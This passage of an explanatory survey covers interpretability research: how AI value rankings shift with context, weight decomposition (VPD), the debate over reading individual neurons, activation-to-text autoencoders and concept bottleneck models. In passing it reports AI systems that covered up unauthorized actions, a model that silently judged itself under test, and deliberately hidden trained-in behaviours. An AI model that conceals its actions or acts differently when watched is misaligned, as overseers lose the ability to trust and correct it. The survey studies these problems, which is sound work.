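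The broad order of the outcomes was nearly the same in every context, with an average rank correlation of .96, but finer comparisons were less stable. On average across the models, 60.8% of the outcomes had significantly different ranks in at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of the changes concern the priorities safety researchers most want to know. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. This was true for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

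Exchange rates exaggerate some of this instability. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every exchange rate against it doubles, although its rank may hardly change. Comparing the highest and lowest of five values also gives a larger ratio than comparing two contexts at a time, which typically gave 1.55. But even when compared with a large, fixed sum of money, the value of a life still varied by a factor of 1.89 in the median case.

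Trhlik and colleagues found that rewording a question mattered much less than changing the task. In their other experiment, in which models compared countries, changing the context significantly changed one model's preferences in 37% of tests, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. Wording can have larger effects in other settings. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested whether seven models would adopt a suggested default value even when it was a bad one. Four mostly rejected it under the first wording, but three of those four mostly adopted it after a small change in wording. The study concludes that a tendency to follow defaults is a property of the model and the wording together.

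A model's value priorities also depend on how the question is asked. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that the priorities of ten models shifted between abstract questionnaires and concrete conflicts. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites work in which priorities changed between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. A model that ranks honesty first on a questionnaire may therefore rank it lower when a lie would spare a friend's feelings.

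A model can give different verdicts even when the trade-off is fixed. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. They varied how the switch worked or who the people were. The model recommended intervening in 19 versions, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. Each version had only one response, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

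Dasdan and colleagues also examined the neurons that were most active during each response, using descriptions that another AI system had written. About 5% of these neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In the trolley problems, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third overall, compared with ninth in other moral questions. Dasdan and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't show that a neuron influences the verdict, so this difference doesn't establish that ethics has a higher priority in trolley problems. A neuron's influence can be weak, as it was for the 45 neurons in the Moral Machine network.

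A language model's context is part of its input, so a priority that changes with the context is an interaction, like the switch in the braking network. An average over contexts hides it in the same way. Trhlik and colleagues recommend reporting every estimate of a model's values together with the context that produced it. They also note that their data can't show whether the context changes what a model favours or what it infers about the answer its user expects.

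## Finding mechanisms in the weights of language models

A language model's choices can reveal its priorities, but they don't show which parts of the model produce those priorities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by dividing a network into pieces whose function a person can describe. They disagree about whether those pieces are individual hidden units, patterns that a second model extracts from the activations, or parts of the weights.

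### Why a single weight says little

Each first-layer weight in the braking network applies to a named input, such as closeness. A language model's inputs are tokens, and the numbers in their embeddings have no names. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes apart a small language model that represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and passes it through four layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) with 3,072 hidden units. A weight of 0.3 might link the 412th number in the list to the 1,905th hidden unit, but knowing this is of little use because neither the number nor the unit has a known meaning.

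The numbers in the list may not have separate meanings. Suppose a unit applies the weights (0.3, 0.1) to the list (2, -1), which gives a sum of 0.5. A quarter turn changes the list to (1, 2) and the weights to (-0.1, 0.3), and the sum is still 0.5. In a transformer like this one, someone could merge the scale factors of the normalisation steps into the matrices that follow them, then rotate the whole 768-number list and adjust every matrix that uses it or adds to it. This would change nearly every weight without changing any output. The rotation preserves only the match between a whole pattern of weights and a whole pattern of activations.

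The hidden units of a feed-forward block can't be mixed in this way, because the activation function acts on each one separately. That makes them a more natural place to look for meaning. Interpretability researchers call them neurons, and say that a neuron fires when its activation is large.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early studies of image classifiers found many neurons that fired for one recognisable thing, but others seemed to respond to several. The most famous of these, in the widely studied classifier InceptionV1, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to apparently unrelated inputs is called polysemantic.

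The leading explanation was superposition. As Cammarata describes the idea in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), a network that runs out of neurons stops grouping related things and starts grouping unrelated ones, simply because they don't interfere with each other.

A network can represent three concepts with two neurons, for example, by giving each concept its own direction:

A = (1, 0), B = (-0.5, 0.87), C = (-0.5, -0.87)

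To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's direction and adds up the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C give -0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. If A and B are both present, their checks fall to 0.5 each. This arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But all three concepts affect the first neuron, so someone who studied that neuron alone would have trouble telling them apart.

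If networks work like this, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to untangle the mixture before they can study the concepts separately. They usually do this by training a second model on the activations. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a much longer list, while a transcoder imitates a feed-forward block using only a few active units at a time.

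Researchers have used these methods to learn a lot about what a network represents. But Bushnaq and colleagues object that the second model has a different mathematical form from the original, so its explanation is hard to relate to the parameters and activation functions that compute the original's output. That makes it difficult to plan a precise edit to the weights, or to predict how the network will behave on data unlike the data used in the study.

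### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues take apart the weights instead, with a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). They express each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part is a rank-one matrix made from two lists of numbers, V_c and U_c. V_c is the pattern of incoming activations that the part responds to, and U_c is the pattern it adds to the output. A part of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent more mechanisms than there are neurons.

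Any matrix has endless decompositions of this kind. Here are two for the first layer of the braking network, whose matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, -1):

- Split by unit: one part has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), the other (0, 0) and (1, -1).
- Split by input: one part has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), which carry confidence, and the other (0, 1) and (0, -1), which carry closeness.

VPD searches for a decomposition in which the network needs as few parts as possible for each input. A part counts as unnecessary only if removing it, fully or partially, in any combination with other unnecessary parts, does not change the output.

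It matters that VPD considers any combination of removals, because removing two parts together can hide the effect of removing one. At (-1, 0.5), the braking network outputs zero, and it still does with both parts of the split by input removed. Removing the confidence part alone leaves h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, so the output rises to 0.5 and the car brakes. VPD therefore counts the confidence part as needed. With the split by unit, every combination of removals gives zero, so neither part is needed.

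VPD gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each token, and requires the output to stay the same when the part is multiplied by any number from g to 1. At (1, 0.5), the braking network's confidence part can shrink to half its size and the output is still exactly 2, but shrinking it further changes the output, so the part's importance is 0.5. The table gives the smallest importances that keep the output exactly the same.

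| Input | Split by unit (h1, h2) | Split by input (confidence, closeness) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| (1, -0.5) | 1, 1 | 0.17, 1 |
| (-1, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0.17, 0 |
| (-1, -0.5) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

Unlike Garson's scores, these numbers don't change if someone rescales a hidden unit. But they don't determine which split is better. VPD penalises the sum of gᵖ over all parts and inputs, where the researchers choose p. With p = 1, the penalty is 4 for the split by unit and 3.33 for the split by input. With p = 0.5, the penalties are 4 and 4.23, so the split by unit now has the lower penalty. Even for a network with two hidden units, the best choice of parts depends partly on how one counts a part that is half needed.

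In a language model nobody can work out the importances by hand, so VPD trains another neural network to predict them, at the same time as it searches for the parts. The training loss has five terms, each multiplied by an adjustable constant:

1. The change in the model's predictions when unneeded parts shrink by random amounts.
2. The same change when a search has chosen the most damaging amounts.
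3. The sum of gᵖ, which favours few parts per token.
4. A penalty on parts that many tokens need.
5. The size of the remainder Δ.

The second term is the main advance on the method's predecessor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which tried only random removals. Random removals can miss serious errors because their effects tend to cancel. Suppose 50 parts judged unneeded each raise an output by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1. Shrinking them all by independent random amounts typically shifts the output by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that lower it shifts the output by 5.

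The fourth term prevents VPD from merging unrelated mechanisms into one part. It penalizes each use of a part more heavily when the part has many uses. A part with full importance on n tokens adds n·log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. One part that does two jobs, each on 8 different tokens, adds 16·log₂(17), or about 65, while two separate parts add about 51 in total. The third term would penalize both arrangements equally.

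### Results on a small language model

The model has 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on ordinary text, then used VPD to decompose the 24 matrices in its attention and feed-forward blocks, which hold about 28 million of those parameters. They left out the matrix that converts between tokens and embeddings. VPD could use up to 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and an average token needed 205 of those, or 2.1%.

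To find out how much of the model's behaviour these parts capture, the researchers ran the model with different parts switched on and measured its loss at predicting text. They also worked out how much of the original training run was needed to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
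| Unneeded parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts add up to nearly the whole model, but the few that VPD selects for each token predict noticeably worse. A loss of 2.71 is equivalent to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and 2.94 to choosing among 19. By this measure, an explanation that lists only the selected parts leaves out most of what the model learned after the first eighth of its training. Other methods also lose a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million items that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though they warn that the percentages may not be comparable between models.

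The decomposition also falls short of its own strictest requirement, because a long enough search can find combinations of "unneeded" parts whose removal severely damages the model. After a 20-step search for damaging removals, the predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but this leaves it unclear how much robustness a faithful decomposition should have.

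When VPD and transcoders each replaced all four feed-forward blocks at once, VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active pieces, whether those were counted per matrix, per block or by their total number of parameters. This comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train to match each layer's output. When both trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it did better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it had not trained for.

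In another test, a language model had to pick out the one text that did not belong among several that activated the same part. VPD's parts did about as well as those of ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD's clearest advantage is that the number of parts it finds depends little on the size the researcher chooses. A larger transcoder tends to split broad concepts into narrower ones, so it finds more of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual capacity, it still used 6,500 to 7,000 parts, counting only those active at least once per million tokens. The requirement about combinations explains the difference. If VPD divided one mechanism into several near-copies and treated only one as necessary at a time, switching the others back on would make the output too large.

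### What the parts do

Many of the parts in the attention blocks have a recognisable role. In the model's second layer (labelled layer 1), one part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, another to the word "it", and another to words such as "there" that often come before such verbs. Others respond to punctuation, to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", or to words about position in time.

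The query and key matrices are both sums of parts, so an attention score is a sum over pairs of one query part and one key part. That layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which makes 720 possible pairs, but most of a score may come from just a few of them. For instance, the query part for "to be" and the key part for "it" together detect phrases like "it is".

Many language models have an attention head that mostly draws on the token just before the current one. In the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied, researchers would normally single out one head in the layer for this role, but other heads do the same to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues examined in detail the pair of query and key parts with the largest weights. In several heads, this pair interacts strongly when two tokens are close together and weakly or negatively when the tokens are far apart. When the researchers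 removed the query parts one at a time, only removing the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

This result is stronger than a label based on the texts that activate a part, because the researchers predicted the part's effect from its weights and confirmed the prediction by removing the part. The result also shows that the mechanisms that training produces don't have to match the heads in the model's design.

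The researchers also linked parts into longer circuits for behaviours such as choosing a gendered possessive pronoun ("his" or "her") and closing a bracket. As a proof of concept, they used the parts to edit the model's parameters by hand, with predictable effects on how it predicts emotions. Rank-one parts suit such edits because one can in principle keep the pattern that triggers a part and replace only what it adds.

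The model is tiny by current standards, with about 1/2,600 as many parameters as GPT-3. Some parts still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming pattern was strongly positive or strongly negative. The automatic labels did not show that certain parts respond to a token's position in the text rather than its meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best loss terms, and they note that calling the parts the network's true mechanisms assumes that a network of this size has true mechanisms.

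### The case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, as do several of these researchers, argues that none of this untangling may be necessary. His essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, appeared in October 2026 and spread widely. He helped establish the evidence for polysemantic neurons and now thinks that he and others misread it.

Cammarata's first argument is based on InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron, but he found that its neurons covered broader categories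 instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In his view, the original neurons were hard to interpret because of flaws in the architecture and weak tools.

Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article from 19 October, he now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. One could test this by showing the network V shapes that are part of neither. In another example, a circuit seemed to spread a car concept into a set of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right form.

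He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished network might think these uses were unrelated. The only way to find the connection is to follow the neuron through training, because the final weights don't contain that history.

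In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

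The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before we ignore it. One neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, but its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against taking the number as precise and cares more about why things share a neuron. If the reasons are orderly, we learn something from studying the neuron even when it has two jobs, whereas under superposition the combination would be an accident.

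### Objections and tests

*MIT Technology Review* also gathered objections, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public too optimistic a view of the field. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

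Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible because they measure different things. A person could label every neuron in a model correctly and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer.

More systematic evidence came in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay on which Cammarata was a co-author, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. They report three findings:

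- Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token increased the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons have a single role, or one that far outweighs the rest. The researchers identified roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output.
- AI agents wrote descriptions from which another model could tell, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire on a given passage or on random text.

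The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A rough description such as "places in the western United States" would often be enough to distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values for the silenced neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues also found that descriptions work best for strong activations, which the model depends on most. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

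All of the companion paper's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept the permitted increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
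| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed still rises about 20-fold. At ten words per neuron, describing the neurons needed for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take nearly three million words.

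The reply also casts doubt on the original figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of neurons, but that figure excludes a block that processes every token, which they left intact. When inneratom-ai counted that block, their rule kept about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. These results don't directly test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but they show that even if the claim is true, the explanation of a single prediction can still be far too long to read.

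VPD needed 205 parts per token, far fewer than the 14,000 neurons of the smallest Gemma model. The comparison is rough, since VPD's model was a quarter of the size and its loss rose by about 8%, but it suggests that parts of weights could give shorter explanations than neurons. However, researchers can study neurons in a very large model without first training a decomposition.

### What a neuron adds to the output

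A neuron can also look confusing because researchers describe what makes it fire but not what it does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases, but an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

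A neuron's outgoing weights form a fixed list that the model multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to its running total for the token. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these lists with the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe this tool as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the gradient of each output, and the lens averages these tables over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some tokens add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

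Looking at contributions this way, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to that fact.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether this is useful. Neurons selected from descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's outgoing list to the activations steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped to find behaviours deliberately trained into a model and hidden, partly through comparisons with an earlier version of the model.

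### From mechanisms to text

While this debate continued, two of the largest interpretability teams reduced their efforts to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but it now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

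Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

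Researchers can inspect activations by translating them into text with a natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information gets a lower reward.

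During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed someone was testing it but didn't say so. The researchers had to check their case studies with independent methods because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. A false description would work equally well if the second copy had learned which activations usually go with it. The danger Jacovi and Goldberg described, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, is therefore greater for fluent text than for a list of neurons.

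These tools also differ from a decomposition of the weights in that they describe what the model represented at one moment, on one input. An investigator asking about a particular incident usually wants to know just that, but it doesn't show what the model would do on other inputs, which the weights determine.

Researchers began studying mechanisms partly to answer that wider question. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's founders hoped to explain, and even anticipate, harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Researchers base their descriptions of neurons on texts where they have seen those neurons fire, so the descriptions are likely to be least reliable in unexpected situations.

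### From a readable part to a priority

Even if researchers could label every neuron in a model correctly, the neurons' outgoing weights would not show whether safety takes priority in its decisions. Suppose one neuron fires on signs of danger and adds twice its activation to the score for "stop", while another fires on signs of hurry and adds its own activation to the score for "continue". If a request activates the danger neuron at 1 and the hurry neuron at 3, "continue" wins by 3 to 2. The outcome also depends on how strongly each neuron fires, which depends on all the earlier layers, and later layers can still change it.

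The labels show that the model registers both danger and hurry, but not which one prevails. The model's choices alone might not reveal that it registers both if the two had never conflicted. Removing 45 neurons from the Moral Machine network left most of the moral hierarchy intact, even though those neurons could almost reproduce it. If priorities are spread over many neurons, as facts are, finding one relevant neuron will rarely be enough.

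The tests that support these methods are also weak evidence about rare conflicts, because they average over ordinary text. They permit a 2.9% increase on a loss of 2.71, or about 0.08. If a simplified version of a model failed badly on one token in 10,000, adding 10 to the loss each time, the average loss would rise by only 0.001, and the version would easily pass even if those tokens were the ones where someone's safety was at stake.

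Studying a model's mechanisms and choices together is more informative than studying either alone. Researchers could estimate the model's attribute weights from its choices, remove or edit the part they suspect of causing it to prioritize safety, and estimate the weights again. If the weight on safety fell while the others stayed the same, that part would be a cause of the priority. Bushnaq and colleagues made a similarly precise edit by hand in a small model, but it changed predictions about emotions rather than a choice between conflicting considerations.

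## Networks built so that their weights can be read

The methods so far all start with a trained network. Another approach is to restrict a model's form before training so that its weights have a known meaning. The restriction may reduce accuracy, and it is worthwhile only if people can use what they learn from the weights.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for this approach. She argues that decisions such as parole and medical treatment should use models that are interpretable by construction, such as short lists of rules. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, and she uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and one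 that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives wrong explanations for the other 10% of cases.

Even an imitation that gives the same outputs as the original model may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in which case race was a proxy for them in the journalists' model.

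Rudin considers it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes, at least for data whose features are meaningful. Many people accept black boxes because of this belief. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error, compared with 2% of forms with two. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements.

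She therefore proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule, which would exclude nearly all black boxes because failing to find an interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists.

One reply to Rudin is that her claim about explanations applies to imitations of a model, such as LIME's, but not to every post hoc score. The braking network's gradient gives the exact effect of a small change, though this is less than an explanation of how the model works. Another reply is that the evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of meaningful features. Rudin argues that image models can be interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy, but nobody has built a conversational system from a short list of rules. Other models can also fit the data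 as well as an interpretable one does. The three rules for reoffending describe their own predictions faithfully, but a different short list might predict just as well from other features.

### Additive networks

A linear model is easy to read because each input makes a separate contribution. An additive network keeps the contributions separate but lets each one follow a curve:

y = b + Σ f_i(x_i)

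Each f_i is a small neural network whose only input is x_i. Instead of reading the weights inside it, one can plot its output over the whole range of x_i. A lender's plot for income might rise steeply up to €30,000 and then flatten. The prediction is exactly the sum of the plotted values and the constant b, so the plots completely describe the model.

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural Additive Models* that such networks were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best earlier additive models, which used boosted trees to fit each feature's curve.

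An additive network can't represent a switch. The table shows its best fit to the four points from the braking network's first example.

| Confidence | Closeness | Braking network | Best additive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | -0.5 | -2 | -1 |
| -1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| -1 | -0.5 | 0 | -1 |

The additive version captures half of the variance. It brakes equally hard for a pedestrian whether the sensor is trusted or unreliable, which is too weak when the sensor is trusted. Its value for confidence is zero at both levels. Connection weights also gave confidence a score of zero, which was misleading because the braking network did use it. The additive version's zero is correct because it ignores confidence, but the car brakes less well.

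Adding a term f_12(x1, x2), which can be plotted as a surface, would restore the switch. But 30 inputs give 435 pairs of inputs to inspect, and no simple plot can show an interaction between four inputs.

Correlated inputs make these curves unreliable for the same reason they make linear weights unreliable. If a camera and a radar always give the same reading, adding any curve to the camera's plot and subtracting it from the radar's leaves every prediction on the data unchanged.

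### Coefficients that change with the input

LocalGLMnet, a design from actuarial science, keeps the form of a linear model but has a neural network compute the coefficients for each input:

y = b + Σ β_i(x)·x_i

The model is linear if the coefficients never change, and it is an additive network if each β_i depends only on x_i. In general each coefficient can depend on every input, so the design can represent the braking network exactly. The table gives two sets of coefficient functions that do so. The second set adds closeness to the first coefficient and subtracts confidence from the second coefficient.

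| Input | Output | First version (confidence, closeness) | Second version (confidence, closeness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0, 4 | 0.5, 3 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3, 1 | 3.5, 1 |
| (-1, 0.5) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

The first version is easy to read, since the coefficient for closeness falls from 4 to 0 as the sensor becomes unreliable. The second version always gives the same output as the first, because the extra terms x2·x1 and -x1·x2 cancel. But it gives closeness a coefficient of 1 when the sensor is unreliable and closeness has no effect. At (1, 0.5) its coefficient for closeness is 3, although a small increase in closeness raises the output at a rate of 4. Training that rewards only accurate predictions does not favor the first version over the second. The flexibility that lets LocalGLMnet keep its accuracy therefore makes its coefficients less reliable as explanations, and anyone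 using them should compare them across several retrained networks.

### Concept bottlenecks

Both of these designs need inputs that mean something individually, and the pixels of an X-ray don't. A concept bottleneck model first converts the input into concepts that people have named, then makes its prediction from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder g is usually a large network. If f is a single linear layer, ŷ = b + Σ w_j·ĉ_j, and each weight shows how much a named concept counts toward the prediction. A user can correct a concept value that the encoder predicted wrongly and see how the prediction changes.

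*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on two tasks, grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying 200 species of birds in photographs. It reports accuracy competitive with ordinary networks. The drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two tasks, had ten clinical concepts for each knee and 112 concepts, such as a red wing, for the birds.

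The last layer's weights don't show how the encoder detects a concept. For example, a bottleneck version of the braking network might have one concept, "confirmed pedestrian nearby", and compute y = 2·ĉ. Its last layer would be easy to read, but the switch would now be inside the encoder.

A more serious problem is leakage, which means that a concept's value carries information its name doesn't cover. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.90 for an aggressive tumour that hasn't spread and 0.99 for one that has. Both values round to 1, so the concept looks perfectly accurate.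 The last layer can then compute

score = 100·ĉ - 95

and recommend intensive treatment if the score is positive. The scores are -5 and 4. The weight of 100 seems to show that the tumour's appearance determines the treatment, but between these two patients the difference comes entirely from the spread. If a doctor looks at the 0.90, agrees that the tumour is aggressive and sets the concept to 1, the score rises to 5, and the model recommends treatment for a cancer that has spread.

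Leakage can be measured in bits of information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, Ĉ_i is the model's value for a concept, C_i is the true value and Y is the label. Suppose the label is 1 if either of two concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The true value of one concept then provides 0.31 bits about the label. Knowing the label completely is worth 0.81 bits, so a concept value could leak up to 0.5 bits.

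Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this form. Joint training minimises λ·(concept loss) + (task loss), where λ sets how much the concept loss counts. With λ = 1, the values for the first concept already varied with the label and with the other concept. With λ = 0.01, they resembled the label more than the concept itself.

The surest way to stop leakage is to train the two parts separately and round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the last layer. But the last layer then can't use any information that the list of concepts leaves out. In the cancer example, the rounded model could no longer tell which tumours had spread and would make worse recommendations. Some of a bottleneck's competitive accuracy may therefore come from leakage, in which case a version with readable weights would be less accurate.

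Concept embedding models instead give the last layer a list of numbers for each concept. They are often more accurate than plain bottlenecks, but Parisini and colleagues argue that this is mainly because the lists carry extra information about the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also states that these models may be less interpretable.

Low leakage is not enough to make a model readable either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and only 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM's leakage was so low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Researchers can guard against this by also checking that the concepts matter. One test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts, which should reduce a model's accuracy to chance if its predictions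 depend on what the concepts mean. The paper's proposed model passed, while an earlier one whose last layer uses continuous concept values leaked strongly.

### Concepts in a self-driving car

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) applies the bottleneck idea to a real car. Kenny (2024) and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. The car's planner is a neural network that summarises the scene around the vehicle and chooses a trajectory. CW-Net goes in the middle of the planner:

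1. The original network turns the sensor data into its usual summary of the scene, a list of activations.
2. CW-Net converts the summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
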